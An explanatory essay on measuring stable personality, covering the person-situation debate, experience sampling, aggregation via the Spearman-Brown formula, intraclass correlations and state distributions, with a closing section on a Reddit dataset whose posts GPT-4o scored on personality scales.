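# Averages or Distributions: Measuring Stable Character in People and Language Models

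## Traits, states and the dispute over consistent behaviour

Personality psychology studies lasting differences between people, such as how readily they talk to strangers or whether they return a lost wallet. It calls these differences traits. Many researchers describe people by five broad traits, known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect (which some psychologists prefer to call "openness"). Honesty and courage are also traits, but philosophers count them as parts of moral character because they attract praise and blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* uses responsibility to separate moral traits from other traits. People earn moral credit for being honest but not for preferring coffee to tea.

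A state is how extraverted, honest and so on someone is at one moment. Psychologists rate states on the same content as traits, so "talkative" can describe a person's general manner or only the past half-hour. An occasion is one moment at which a researcher takes a state rating, and a situation is the setting the person is in at the time, such as a seminar, a party or an unsupervised exam. Two occasions can fall in the same situation or in different ones, and a person might behave alike at two Tuesday seminars but quite differently at a party.

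Many definitions of a trait include an empirical claim. The psychologist Lawrence Pervin defined a trait as a disposition shown in "consistent patterns of functioning across a range of situations". On that definition, a woman whose behaviour changes with every setting has no traits, however much she differs from her neighbours over a year. In *Character and Consistency*, the philosopher John Doris (2002) proposes a looser, probabilistic definition, on which someone with a trait will act in keeping with it markedly more often than chance in situations that call for it. He adds that situations are informative when people behave differently in them. Being gregarious at a party where nearly everyone is gregarious is poor evidence of extraversion.

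### Experience sampling

The cheapest way to measure a trait is a questionnaire. Respondents rate how well each description in a list fits them in general, and their average rating is the questionnaire score. The score depends on memory and self-image rather than observed behaviour. Doris argues that psychologists have relied on such tests largely because systematically observing behaviour is difficult and expensive. He cites a 1995 review by Holzman and Kagan for the claim that self-reports and observed behaviour often correlate minimally or not at all.

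Experience sampling is a compromise between the two. Researchers ask people several times a day what they are doing and feeling at that moment. *Experience Sampling Methods* (Conner, Tennen and colleagues, 2009) describes the result as a series of snapshots of daily life, which researchers can use to find patterns within one person as well as differences between people. The psychologist William Fleeson uses the method to study behaviour. In the design he sets out in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), participants carry a handheld device for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate from 1 to 7 how well each of the Big Five traits describes their current behaviour.

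Maya, an invented student, rates her extraversion five times during one day of such a study. At ten she is in a lecture, where she has asked one question, and she enters a 4. At half past twelve she is at lunch with friends and enters a 6. When the device prompts her later, she enters a 3 in the library, where she has not spoken for two hours, a 5 while cooking with a flatmate, and a 7 at a birthday party. The ratings sum to 25, so her mean for the day is 5.

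The standard deviation measures how far the ratings spread around that mean. Maya's five ratings lie 1, 1, 2, 0 and 2 points away from 5. Squaring those distances gives 1, 1, 4, 0 and 4, which average 2, and the square root of 2 is about 1.4. A standard deviation of 0 would mean that she entered the same number every time. Psychologists use the term "within-person variability" for this spread of one person's states around that person's own mean.

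Maya's ratings are still self-reports, so she may flatter herself. But she is judging only the last few minutes rather than her whole life, and she leaves a record of each occasion.

### Deceit in schoolchildren

The scientific argument over consistency goes back to American schools of the 1920s. Many educators then believed that teachers could make a child honest, and that the child would be honest at home and in the street as well as in the classroom. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, tested this idea in the Character Education Inquiry, which ran from 1925 to 1930 and was funded by John D. Rockefeller. Fairchild's (2006) dissertation on the Inquiry's influence describes its methods in detail. For the first volume, *Studies in Deceit* (1928), 10,865 pupils each spent about four hours on tests that gave them a chance to cheat, lie or steal.

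In one of Hartshorne and May's cheating tests, pupils answered multiple-choice questions on the meanings of words. The researchers collected the papers and copied every answer. At a later session, they returned the originals with an answer key and let the pupils mark their own work while the examiner paid no attention. They then compared each paper with its copy to see who had changed answers to raise a score. In another test, children tried to solve puzzles with their eyes shut. Hartshorne and May put the odds of solving one wooden block puzzle honestly three times in a row at 1 in 4,096, so a child who managed it had almost certainly peeked. To test for stealing, they gave each pupil a numbered box of puzzles containing a dime, apparently left over from a puzzle the class had not been asked to solve, and checked which boxes came back without it. They also tested for lying by asking the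 children whether they had cheated.

Doris reports that the pupils behaved inconsistently even between quite similar situations. They did not divide into honest and dishonest children, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is "a function of the situation", a view they called the doctrine of specificity. On this view, what a child does depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar ones and on how far the child understands what the act implies, and not on "any mysterious entity residing within the child". They remarked that many boys use one vocabulary at Sunday school, another at the dinner table and a third in the alley.

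Some of Hartshorne and May's other results fit this doctrine badly. According to Fairchild, they also reported that deception ran in families, that more intelligent children cheated less, and that whatever consistency pupils had came from experience before the fifth grade. If conduct depended on the test situation alone, siblings taking the same tests would be no more alike than unrelated children. Hartshorne and May also claimed to have measured deception only in the types of situation they had studied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy overstates the Inquiry's findings by reporting no correlation across situations. The correlations were low but not zero, which is evidence of a weak common tendency.

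### Mischel's .3 to .4

Forty years later Walter Mischel reviewed this study and others like it in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). By then psychologists had a good defence of traits against the objection that people act differently in different places. An extravert may talk less in a seminar than at a party and still be the most talkative person in both, because everyone else talks less in the seminar too. Psychologists can test this by correlating behaviour in the two situations across the same group of people. A correlation of 1 means that people keep the same relative standing in both situations, and a correlation of 0 means that their standing at the party does not help predict their standing in the seminar.

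Mischel found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4. If talkativeness follows a bell curve in both settings, a correlation of .3 means that someone in the more talkative half of the party has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the more talkative half of the seminar. At .4 the chance is about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Some talkativeness carries over, but an observer who met the guests at the party would often misjudge how talkative they would be in the seminar.

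Mischel called the prevailing conception of broad traits "untenable". He accepted that experience and constitution produce vast individual differences, but objected that personality psychologists had assumed a great deal of consistency across situations without showing it.

In Darley and Batson's 1973 Good Samaritan study, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, people on their way to give a talk passed a stranger in apparent distress. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent helped, compared with 10 per cent of those in a hurry. Defenders of character answer that the hurried may have weighed a promise to be punctual against the stranger's need, which would make the variation a sign of good judgement rather than unreliability. That defence is weaker for passers-by who never noticed the stranger. The experiment also bears on a different point from Mischel's.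 Darley and Batson compared groups of people, so they measured how far a situation can move average behaviour. They did not measure whether the individuals who help most readily in one setting also do so in the next, as a correlation would.

### What each side concluded

The defenders of traits held that a person's behaviour comes in large part from the person and stays largely the same apart from sensible adjustments. They therefore wanted psychologists to work out which traits exist and what they predict, from happiness to length of life. Their opponents, the situationists, held that behaviour depends mostly on the immediate situation. They thought it rather pointless to call someone extraverted who acts introverted about half the time, and said psychologists would do better to study how people interpret situations and react to them. The interactionists took a middle position. They agreed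 that the situation matters most but thought that people differ reliably in how they react to it.

The two sides disagreed about less than is often supposed. Doris, who sides with the situationists, separates two claims that the word "consistency" tends to blur. He rejects the claim that a trait shows itself across very different situations, but accepts that a person behaves alike when much the same situation recurs. Someone might always be helpful in one setting and always unhelpful in another that looks surprisingly similar, and Doris calls each of these patterns a local trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that all the mainstream parties are now interactionists who take individual differences for granted but still dispute how to characterise them.

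Two replies to Mischel changed the debate. In 1979, Seymour Epstein argued that a person's average behaviour is easier to predict than a single act because variations around the mean "tend to cancel out", in the words of W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*. Fleeson concluded from his 2001 studies that both sides were right, the situationists about momentary behaviour and the trait psychologists about averages over weeks.

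### Two people with the same average

If both sides of the dispute were right, it is no longer obvious what a description of someone's personality should contain. It could be a questionnaire score, an averaged state (the mean of many states the person recorded as they happened), or a state distribution (how often the person is at each level from 1 to 7 over many occasions). The question is which of these, when estimated from a limited number of answers or occasions, best describes how the person differs from others and best predicts how they will behave on occasions not yet recorded.

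Two invented people, Ruth and Leo, illustrate the difference. Each rates their own extraversion five times a day for eight days, giving forty ratings per person. The table shows how many times each person reported each level.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Leo | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 2.4 |

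Ruth would probably score near 4 on a questionnaire. Leo's score is harder to predict, because he might average his behaviour and choose 4, or remember the parties and choose 6. If he chooses 4, a psychologist who sees only the two questionnaires will think he is like Ruth.

Ruth and Leo both have an averaged state of 4. That is about the best forecast of how outgoing Leo will be on average over the next month, provided that his life goes on much as before. This condition matters because, as Doris points out, most people encounter a fairly regular set of situations, so their steady behaviour may owe more to steady surroundings than to steady character. The average predicts single occasions well for Ruth but poorly for Leo. A guess of 4 falls within one point of Ruth's rating on all forty occasions, but within one point of Leo's on only ten. Fleeson drew a similar pair of curves, one narrow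 and one wide, and judged that "moderately extraverted" would accurately describe the person with the narrow curve, while a trait label would fit the other person only on occasion.

The distribution shows that Leo was at 7 a quarter of the time and Ruth never was, which the averages hide. But it takes more data to estimate. Forty ratings fix a mean fairly well but show only roughly how often someone reaches the extremes, and if the distribution of Leo's ratings looked quite different over the next eight days, the table would describe only the period sampled, not his stable character. The counts also don't show when the 7s occurred. Leo may always be loud among friends and silent among strangers, and anyone trying to predict his behaviour would want to know that first.

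## What an average of behaviour captures

Leo's averaged state is 4, although he rated himself a 4 on only four of his forty occasions. Seymour Epstein made the best argument for computing such an average in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), his reply to Mischel. Epstein argued that a single act is poor evidence about a person because many passing influences affect it. These influences differ between occasions, so they largely cancel when a researcher averages many acts, leaving the person's typical level, which Epstein held to be stable. If he was right, single acts should correlate weakly even among people with strong traits, so Mischel's correlations of .3 to .4 are no reason to abandon the idea of traits.

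### Pooling single acts

Suppose Maya says nothing in Tuesday's seminar. She may be a quiet person, but she may also have slept badly, skipped the reading or sat next to a student who never stopped talking. An observer who sees only that seminar can't tell these explanations apart. In a later paper, Epstein wrote that single items of behaviour tend to be "too unreliable and too narrow in scope" to measure a broad trait. An act is unreliable evidence if the same person might well act otherwise next time, and narrow evidence if it reflects only a small part of the trait. Watching Maya in twenty seminars would give a good estimate of how talkative she is in seminars, but that evidence would still be too narrow to show how extraverted she is. An observer would also have to watch her in other settings, such as lunches and parties.

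Averaging can cancel the effects of a bad night that lowers one rating and a birthday that raises another, but it does not remove an influence that pushes every rating the same way. If Maya rates herself a point too high whenever the device prompts her, her mean will be a point too high whether she gives five ratings or five hundred. Ratings taken close together also share influences. A headache that lasts all afternoon lowers two or three ratings together, so twenty ratings from one weekend contain less information than twenty spread over a month.

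Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, collected 3,512 reports from 42 people at randomly chosen moments, or about 84 from each. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's mean levels tended to be both stable over time and consistent across situations. People whose own responses were similar across one pair of situations were usually consistent across other pairs too, so the mean may summarise some people better than others.

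### The Spearman-Brown formula

In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for calculating how much more reliable a test becomes when the examiner adds questions. Psychologists can use it equally well to calculate how much more reliable an average should become when they observe behaviour on more occasions.

Treat each rating as the sum of two parts, the person's own long-run mean and a deviation peculiar to the occasion. Let B be the variance of the long-run means, which measures how much people differ from one another, and let W be the variance of the deviations. Two single occasions then correlate across people at

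r = B / (B + W).

This r is also the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of all the variance in states that lies between persons rather than within them. Now average k occasions for each person. B stays as it was, because a person brings the same long-run mean to every occasion. W shrinks to W/k, because independent deviations partly offset one another. Two such averages, taken from separate sets of k occasions, therefore correlate at B / (B + W/k), and a little algebra turns this into

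kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = .3 and k = 20, the numerator is 6 and the denominator is 6.7, which gives .90. Someone in the more extraverted half of the group on one set of twenty occasions would have about an 85 per cent chance of being in that half on the next twenty. With only one occasion in each set, the chance would be about 60 per cent. The table shows the result for other values.

| Correlation between single occasions | Averages of 5 | Averages of 10 | Averages of 20 | Averages of 40 |
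|---|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | .36 | .53 | .69 | .82 |
| .2 | .56 | .71 | .83 | .91 |
| .3 | .68 | .81 | .90 | .94 |
| .4 | .77 | .87 | .93 | .96 |

Actual averages correlate much as the formula predicts. When Fleeson compared each participant's mean rating in one week with their mean in another, the correlations were typically around .9, which he counts among the highest in psychology. A participant who answers five prompts a day gives 35 ratings in a week, and for two averages of 35 ratings to correlate at .9, single ratings need to correlate at only about .2. Mischel's low figures are therefore compatible with Fleeson's high ones, which are higher because Fleeson averaged more acts, not because he found people's acts to be more alike than Mischel thought.

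Older people's averages are at least as steady. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) reports week-to-week correlations of .93 to .96 for participants' average levels of open, extraverted and neurotic experience.

A correlation depends only on people's relative standing, so it could still be .9 if everyone became a full point more extraverted in the second week. But Fleeson also plotted the weekly means against each other and found that each person's two means were almost identical, so in his data people's average levels were stable as well as their ranking.

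Epstein warned that inappropriate aggregation loses information and can even lower reliability and validity. For example, if a researcher averaged hours spent talking with hours spent alone, extraverts would tend to score high on the first and low on the second, so the differences between people would cancel along with the noise.

### Questionnaire scores and averaged states

A questionnaire score and an averaged state are both averages, but averaging removes different errors from each. Averaging over twenty statements cancels the quirks of their wording, but the score still reflects what respondents believe about themselves in general. Averaging over occasions cancels what was peculiar to each one, but if people habitually rate themselves kindly, that bias remains.

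William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher (2009) measured how closely people's scores on an ordinary Big Five questionnaire match their average reported behaviour. They combined fifteen experience-sampling studies, run over eight years, in which participants filled in the questionnaire and then reported their behaviour, producing more than 20,000 reports. The correlations were between .42 and .56, and almost .60 when the analysis included only the stricter studies. This is strong evidence against the view that people's general descriptions of themselves are barely related to what they do.

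This result depends largely on averaging. For extraversion, questionnaire scores correlated at .42 with the averaged state but at only about .18 with a single rating. *How Stable, Really?*, a paper on how personality and feelings fluctuate over time, describes the questionnaires in Fleeson and Gallagher's studies as predicting single moments well too. That seems overstated, since a correlation of .18 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variance, compared with about 18 per cent for .42.

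Even .56 is well short of the .9 at which averaged states correlate with themselves from week to week, and random error can't explain the whole gap. If repeats correlate with the originals at, say, .9 for the averaged state and .8 for the questionnaire, two measures of exactly the same thing should correlate with each other at about .85, the square root of .9 × .8. The questionnaire and the averaged state evidently measure overlapping but different things.

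Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states* (2026), researchers found a correlation of .44 between questionnaire and averaged state for conscientiousness, but only .18 for agreeableness. The study had 74 participants, so the agreeableness figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to .39. The averages also included weeks when the researchers were trying to change how agreeable or conscientious participants were, which may have obscured the ordinary differences between them. In *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* (2024), Wagner and Gander asked 199 people to keep a diary for two weeks about character strengths such as honesty, kindness and forgiveness. Questionnaire scores agreed well with the averaged daily ratings. How well they agreed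 depended partly on whether people can show a strength at almost any time, as with kindness, or only in certain situations, as with forgiveness, which requires an offence.

If the two averages differ, one may be a better guide to what a person is like. Many psychologists expected it to be the averaged state, because it doesn't ask people to summarise their whole lives. Katherine Finnigan and Simine Vazire (2018) tested this by asking people who knew the participants to describe them. If averaged states capture something that questionnaires miss, they should help to predict these descriptions even after controlling for questionnaire scores. In two samples, averaged states tended to correlate with the descriptions, but more weakly than questionnaire scores did, and they added nothing significant to the prediction beyond those scores. Breil and colleagues (2022) obtained the same result in five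 further studies with 806 participants, which FORRT's catalogue of replications lists as a success in its entry *The incremental validity of average state self-reports over global self-reports of personality*.

This result counts against averaged states, but the test favoured the questionnaires. The informants were also describing what someone is like in general, so their task was closer to the participants' own questionnaire than to a rating of the last half-hour. In one of Breil and colleagues' studies, peers had rated the participants' states, and the averages of those ratings did predict the informants' general descriptions beyond the participants' questionnaires. This suggests that the weakness lies in people rating themselves rather than in averaging over occasions. However, this is only one study, and peers may agree with informants simply because both see the person from outside.

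Predicting a reputation is also different from predicting behaviour. Leo's average self-rated extraversion last week predicts his average next week much better than a questionnaire does, with a correlation of about .9 rather than about .5. Some of that advantage comes from repeating the same method. Leo answers the same questions on the same device in both weeks, so any constant bias in his ratings improves the prediction.

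For many other purposes the choice matters less. *Psychometric evaluation of a Big Five personality state scale* tested short daily scales on 1,041 people and found that the daily ratings were related to other variables much as established questionnaires are. It also reported low reliability and low correlations with an outside criterion, so a week of brief ratings is not necessarily better than a good questionnaire.

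### Memory, self-image and standards

Shchebetenko's *Personality Reported*, a theoretical preprint not yet peer-reviewed, gives an account of how people answer questionnaires. Someone rating the statement "I am talkative" may try to average what they remember, but they may also think of a vivid episode, what friends tell them or the kind of person they would like to be. If Leo chose a 6 because the parties came to mind first, his answer would be too high even if he were sincere.

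People who behave identically can get different scores on a questionnaire because they compare themselves with different people. For example, two women might talk for the same number of minutes each day, but the one who works in a sales office considers herself reserved, while the one who works in an archive considers herself talkative.

Self-flattery alone doesn't explain the gap between questionnaire scores and averaged momentary ratings, because the questionnaire scores aren't always more favourable. *Assessing psychological variables on mobile devices* (2024) asked people about learning in nearly identical words, once in general and then repeatedly in the moment. People said they usually enjoyed and valued learning more than their momentary ratings showed on average, but they also said they usually felt less in control than those ratings showed. The questions were so similar that their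 wording can't account for these differences.

People who rate their behaviour in the moment rely less on memory, but they still have to judge it. Shchebetenko points out that "I was extraverted at the party" is an interpretation of behaviour, unlike a count of how often someone spoke. The sales worker may apply her office's standards to the last half-hour just as she applies them to her whole life. If she does, they will shift all her ratings in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the shift. An averaged state therefore summarises people's interpretations of their behaviour, though it is still closer to the behaviour than a questionnaire score is.

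### Do averages last only because situations repeat?

In her second week, Maya goes to the same lectures, eats with the same friends and studies in the same library as in her first. Her average might hold steady for that reason alone, as Doris's point about regular surroundings suggests. If so, a correlation of .9 between weeks would be evidence of stable routines rather than stable character.

Data from everyday life cannot easily show how much people's situations contribute to the stable differences in their behaviour. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026) recorded both how people behaved and how they perceived the situations they were in. Differences between persons accounted for 48 to 58 per cent of the variance in Big Five states, but only 11 to 25 per cent of the variance in perceived situations. Even these smaller differences could help explain the stable differences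 in behaviour, because the Spearman-Brown formula applies to situations too. At an ICC of .11, two averages of perceived situations, each over fifty occasions, would correlate at .86. Someone who faces slightly more duties than other people would go on facing slightly more, which could help keep their average behaviour stable. Perceptions also depend partly on the perceiver, since a conscientious student may see a duty where a flatmate sees a free afternoon.

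The better test takes the choice of situations away from the participants. In *Trait Enactments as Density Distributions*, Fleeson and Law (2015) brought 97 people into the laboratory for 20 hour-long sessions each and had 183 observers rate their behaviour. The researchers chose the situations, so an extravert could not raise her average by going to more parties. Jayawickreme, in *Tracking contextual personality changes*, describes a similar laboratory study whose 22 activities included bingo, Twister, telling embarrassing stories and discussing dilemmas in medical ethics. If people's averages differ only because their surroundings differ, giving everyone comparable surroundings should remove most of the stable differences between them.

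Fleeson and Law found that individual differences in average behaviour were still highly consistent, with correlations of about .80. This is strong evidence that much of a person's average persists when their surroundings change. The correlations are lower than the .9 found in daily life, and people's regular surroundings may account for some of the gap. But the two studies also differ in who did the rating and how many ratings went into each average, so the gap can't be used to measure the effect of situations.

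The result may overstate how consistent participants are, because observers who have decided that someone is shy may keep seeing shyness. The laboratory also covers a limited range of situations, which excludes grief, drunkenness and looking after a toddler. An average that holds from bingo to medical ethics might still shift after a move to another country. In ordinary life, people also choose many of their own situations, and going to parties is arguably part of being extraverted. An average taken in daily life includes the effects of those choices, while Fleeson and Law's design excludes most of them.

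Fleeson and Law also wanted to know whether people's behaviour varies as much as they report. Participants in an experience-sampling study might exaggerate small changes, or use the whole scale because it is in front of them. *Perceptions of Behavioral Consistency* confirmed that people see their own behaviour as more variable than observers do, so self-ratings could well overstate the variation. But in the ratings made by Fleeson and Law's observers, most of the variability was still within the same person rather than between people. A fixed impression of a participant would make an observer's ratings of that person more alike, so it could not explain this result.

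If situations don't keep the average stable, something about the person presumably does. Gallagher (2010) proposed in his dissertation that acting out of character takes more effort, or self-control, than acting in character. A shy man could then be lively at a dinner but would be unlikely to keep it up every night, so his average would stay the same. The idea is useful because it allows for a person's behaviour to vary widely around a steady average.

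### The average and the next act

A person can have a stable average without usually acting near it. The Spearman-Brown formula divides the variance within persons by the number of occasions, so enough occasions will produce a steady mean however widely someone's behaviour varies. Leo's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.4. If his occasions are independent, a mean of forty ratings will typically miss his long-run mean by only about 0.4, which is 2.4 divided by the square root of 40. His average will fall between roughly 3.6 and 4.4 in two periods out of three, even though half his ratings are 1 or 7.

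The same algebra limits how well an average can predict one new occasion. Even if a psychologist knew everyone's long-run mean exactly, those means would correlate with a single new rating at only the square root of r, or about .55 when r is .3. At that correlation, someone whose long-run mean is in the more extraverted half of the group would have about a 68 per cent chance of being in that half on the next occasion. More sampling would not improve this figure, because the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between occasions, not from error in estimating the person's mean. This is also why aggregation does not persuade Doris when the question is how someone will act on one particular occasion.

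Revelle and Condon (2017), in *Climate:Weather::Traits:State*, compare traits to climate, the long-term average of a place's weather. The comparison fits the averaged state well and also shows its limits. A town with an average temperature of 15 degrees may have mild days all year or hot summers and freezing winters, and a visitor who knew only the average would not know what to pack. Few people in Fleeson and Gallagher's data resembled the mild town, since "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states".

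## The distribution of a person's states

Ruth's state distribution of eight 3s, twenty-four 4s and eight 5s contains more information than her average of 4. Fleeson calls a record of how often a person is at each level a "density distribution" and argues that psychologists should think of a personality as this distribution instead of as a single level. How much they gain depends on how widely a typical person's states spread, and on how much of that spread is real change rather than error in the ratings.

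### Mean, width and shape

Psychologists can summarise a distribution with four numbers. The mean locates its centre and the standard deviation measures its width. Skewness shows whether one tail is longer than the other. To calculate skewness, a researcher cubes each rating's distance from the mean, averages the cubes and divides by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the minus signs and gives large distances far more weight than small ones, so a few very low ratings make the result negative and a few very high ones make it positive.

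Two invented colleagues, Priya and Tom, each rate their own agreeableness forty times. Priya gives herself a 5 thirty times and a 1 ten times, while Tom gives himself a 3 thirty times and a 7 ten times. Both have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 1.7, but Priya's skewness is about −1.2 and Tom's is about +1.2. People who worked with them would notice that Priya is mildly pleasant most of the time and hostile the rest, whereas Tom is usually rather cool and sometimes very kind.

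Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each rating's distance from the mean, so it depends mostly on rare ratings far from the mean. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Someone who alternates between ratings of 3 and 5 has a standard deviation of 1 and a kurtosis of 1. Someone who gives 36 ratings, of which 32 are 4, two are 1 and two are 7, also has a standard deviation of 1, but a kurtosis of 9.

In real data, the shape of the distribution differs from trait to trait. In *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, Gundogdu, Finnerty and colleagues (2017) surveyed 54 employees of an Italian research centre three times each working day for six weeks and collected 3,220 reports. Skewness was close to zero for extraversion and openness. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, it was between −0.86 and −1.09, with a kurtosis of about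 4. The employees mostly reported being fairly warm, careful and calm, but occasionally reported half-hours when they were less so.

The scale probably produces some of that tail. Conscientiousness averaged 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which leaves 1.5 points above the mean and 4.5 below it. These figures also pool everyone's reports, so the tail could come from a few people who are habitually disorganised or from everyone being disorganised occasionally.

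Forty ratings can give only a rough estimate of how often one person reaches an extreme. Leo was at 7 on ten of his forty occasions, or 25 per cent, but even if those occasions were independent, his long-run share of 7s could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 38 per cent.

### Fleeson's 2001 studies

The case for measuring the distribution of a person's states, and not only their average, rests largely on three experience-sampling studies in Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001). Students rated their Big Five states over two to three weeks of everyday life. Fleeson reasoned that the wider a typical person's distribution is, the less of that person's behaviour the mean describes. To judge how wide the distributions were, he compared within-person variability with the spread of all the ratings in the data set, the spread of people's means, and the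 variability of the same people's emotions.

The variability was large by all these standards. One person's ratings spread almost as widely as the whole group's. Measured by standard deviation, the typical student's ratings also varied more over two weeks than the students' means varied from one another. *Traits and Types*, a textbook chapter, reproduces the results for a typical individual, whose ratings for every trait covered almost the entire 7-point scale. Extraversion and conscientiousness fluctuated more than agreeableness or intellect.

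Fleeson used emotion as a benchmark for variability because most people think of happiness and distress as things that come and go. He found that personality states varied just as much as emotions did. This is surprising for conscientiousness, which people commonly regard as a settled habit, but less so for emotional stability, because researchers measure that state with words that name emotions, such as "calm" and "anxious".

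Fleeson also concluded from the same data that the width of a person's distribution is fairly stable, and that part of the variation in extraversion is a response to cues such as the presence of other people.

### The intraclass correlation

The ICC expresses Fleeson's comparison as one number, B / (B + W), where B is the variance between persons and W is the variance within them. When the ICC is below .5, ratings vary more within a person than between persons. At an ICC of .25, the between-person standard deviation is half the standard deviation of all the ratings together (the square root of .25), and the within-person standard deviation is 87 per cent of it (the square root of .75). One student's ratings can therefore spread almost as widely as everyone's.

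Studies of Big Five states often find values well below that. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites a range of .18 to .33 from earlier work. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?* followed more than 900 people for six days and found an ICC of .16 for extraversion and .26 for both agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability).

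A low ICC alone doesn't show whether each person varies a lot or people differ little from one another. In the six-day study, the typical within-person standard deviation was 1.35 for extraversion and 1.01 for agreeableness. Combining these with the ICCs gives a between-person standard deviation of roughly 0.6 for both traits. People therefore differed about as much in their average extraversion as in their average agreeableness, and extraversion had the lower ICC because it fluctuated more within each person. The study suggests that its adjectives may explain this, since anyone can move from "quiet" to "talkative" within an hour, but few people move as quickly from "distrustful" to "trusting".

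An ICC of .25 implies that even people with quite different averages often reverse order from one occasion to another. Suppose Ines's average extraversion is one between-person standard deviation below the group's mean and Omar's is one above it. If averages follow a bell curve, about 84 per cent of people have a higher average than Ines, and about 16 per cent have a higher average than Omar. If each person's states also follow a bell curve, with the same spread for everyone, Ines will still be the more extraverted in about 21 per cent of comparisons between a random occasion of hers and a random occasion of his.

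If the total variance is 1, B is .25 and W is .75. Their averages are half a point on either side of the group's mean, so they are 1 point apart. If their states vary independently and equally, the difference between one of his states and one of hers has a variance of .75 + .75, or 1.5, and a standard deviation of about 1.22. Ines comes out ahead when that difference is below zero, which is 1 / 1.22, or 0.82, standard deviations below its mean. On a bell curve, this happens about 21 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

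| ICC | Random pairs of occasions on which Ines is more extraverted than Omar |
|---|---|
| .18 | 25% |
| .25 | 21% |
| .33 | 16% |
| .50 | 8% |

Random pairing may match Ines at her birthday party with Omar on an afternoon in the library. If both were at the same party, it would raise both their ratings and its effect would partly cancel in the comparison, so she would probably score above him less often. Averaging shrinks the overlap much further. With an ICC of .25, the mean of ten of her occasions would exceed the mean of ten of his in only about one of 200 comparisons.

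The ICC also varies from study to study. Podsakoff, Spoelma and colleagues (2019), in *What Predicts Within-Person Variance in Applied Psychology Constructs?*, analysed 222 studies with 1,051,808 observations in total and found that the within-person share of variance depended on what researchers studied, how they measured it, how they designed the study and whom they recruited.

If a rating of a whole day works like an average of five independent moments, an ICC of .25 for moments becomes about .63 for days, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Recruitment also affects the ICC. A sample from a single sales team will probably contain few very shy people, so B will be small and the ICC low, even if the team's members behave no more variably than anyone else. Two ICCs are therefore comparable only if their studies used similar questions, time spans and people.

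### Trait, state and error

With an ICC of .25, the other 75 per cent of the variance lies within persons. This includes both real change in how people behave and rating error, which occurs when, for example, a participant misreads an adjective, taps the wrong number or can't decide between a 4 and a 5.

Latent state-trait theory, which the psychologist Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed, separates the two by treating each rating as a sum of three parts:

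rating = trait + state + error

Here the trait part is the person's stable level, the state part is the real departure from that level on this occasion, and the error part comes from the measurement. Suppose trait accounts for 25 per cent of the variance, state for 45 and error for 30. The ICC is then .25 and the naive within-person figure is 75 per cent, but only 45 per cent of the variance is real change.

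Separating real change (45 percent) from error (30 percent) requires two ratings per occasion. Suppose each prompt contains two short extraversion scales, each with the shares just given. Scores on the two scales from the same moment have trait and state in common but not error, so they correlate at .25 + .45, or .70. Scores from different occasions have only trait in common, so they correlate at .25. The difference between the two correlations, .45, is the share due to real change.

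A study of managers allows a similar estimate with real data. Beckmann, Wood and Minbashian, in *It depends how you look at it*, gave handheld computers to 115 middle managers at three large Australian companies. The devices prompted them at five random times between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m. each working day for three weeks. Each time, the managers answered seven questions about neuroticism, such as how tense, frustrated or stressed they felt, and four about conscientiousness, such as how hard and how systematically they were working. They completed 4,378 reports, an average of 38 each.

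Variation within persons made up 50.4 per cent of the variance in neuroticism and 74.6 per cent of the variance in conscientiousness. Beckmann and colleagues calculated how consistently a manager's answers to related questions rose and fell together, and obtained a reliability of .79 for both states. Multiplying 74.6 by .79 suggests that about 59 per cent of the total variance in conscientiousness was within-person change shared across the four questions, and about 16 per cent was error. For neuroticism the figures are about 40 and 11 per cent. On this evidence most within-person variation is real, although the uncorrected percentages overstate it.

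Even these estimates may be somewhat high, because anything that shifts all the answers together counts as real change. On all four conscientiousness questions, a higher answer indicates more conscientiousness. A manager who gives higher answers to all of them after good news will appear to be working harder, more systematically and more efficiently, whether or not the work has changed.

### Personality in Reddit posts

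Much weaker evidence for the same conclusion comes from Reddit, a website of topic-based forums. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) presents Chameleon, a data set with three posts from each of 1,667 users who had posted in at least three forums. GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, filled in questionnaires as if it had written each post, and the users themselves answered no questions. GPT-4o's answers were scored on 26 scales covering the Big Five, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

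In this step, GPT-4o worked from a list of features that two programs had extracted from the posts, rather than from the posts themselves. SEANCE matches words against dictionaries of emotional and social terms, while LangExtract used GPT-4o to pick out psychological patterns in the text. Every post therefore had two sets of scores.

The ICCs averaged .26 with SEANCE and .28 with LangExtract, and Harry and colleagues conclude that 72 to 74 per cent of the variance reflects state. They present this as an application of latent state-trait theory, and their equation has separate terms for state and error. But they estimate the two together and count everything outside the ICC as state, so their figure is an upper limit on real change.

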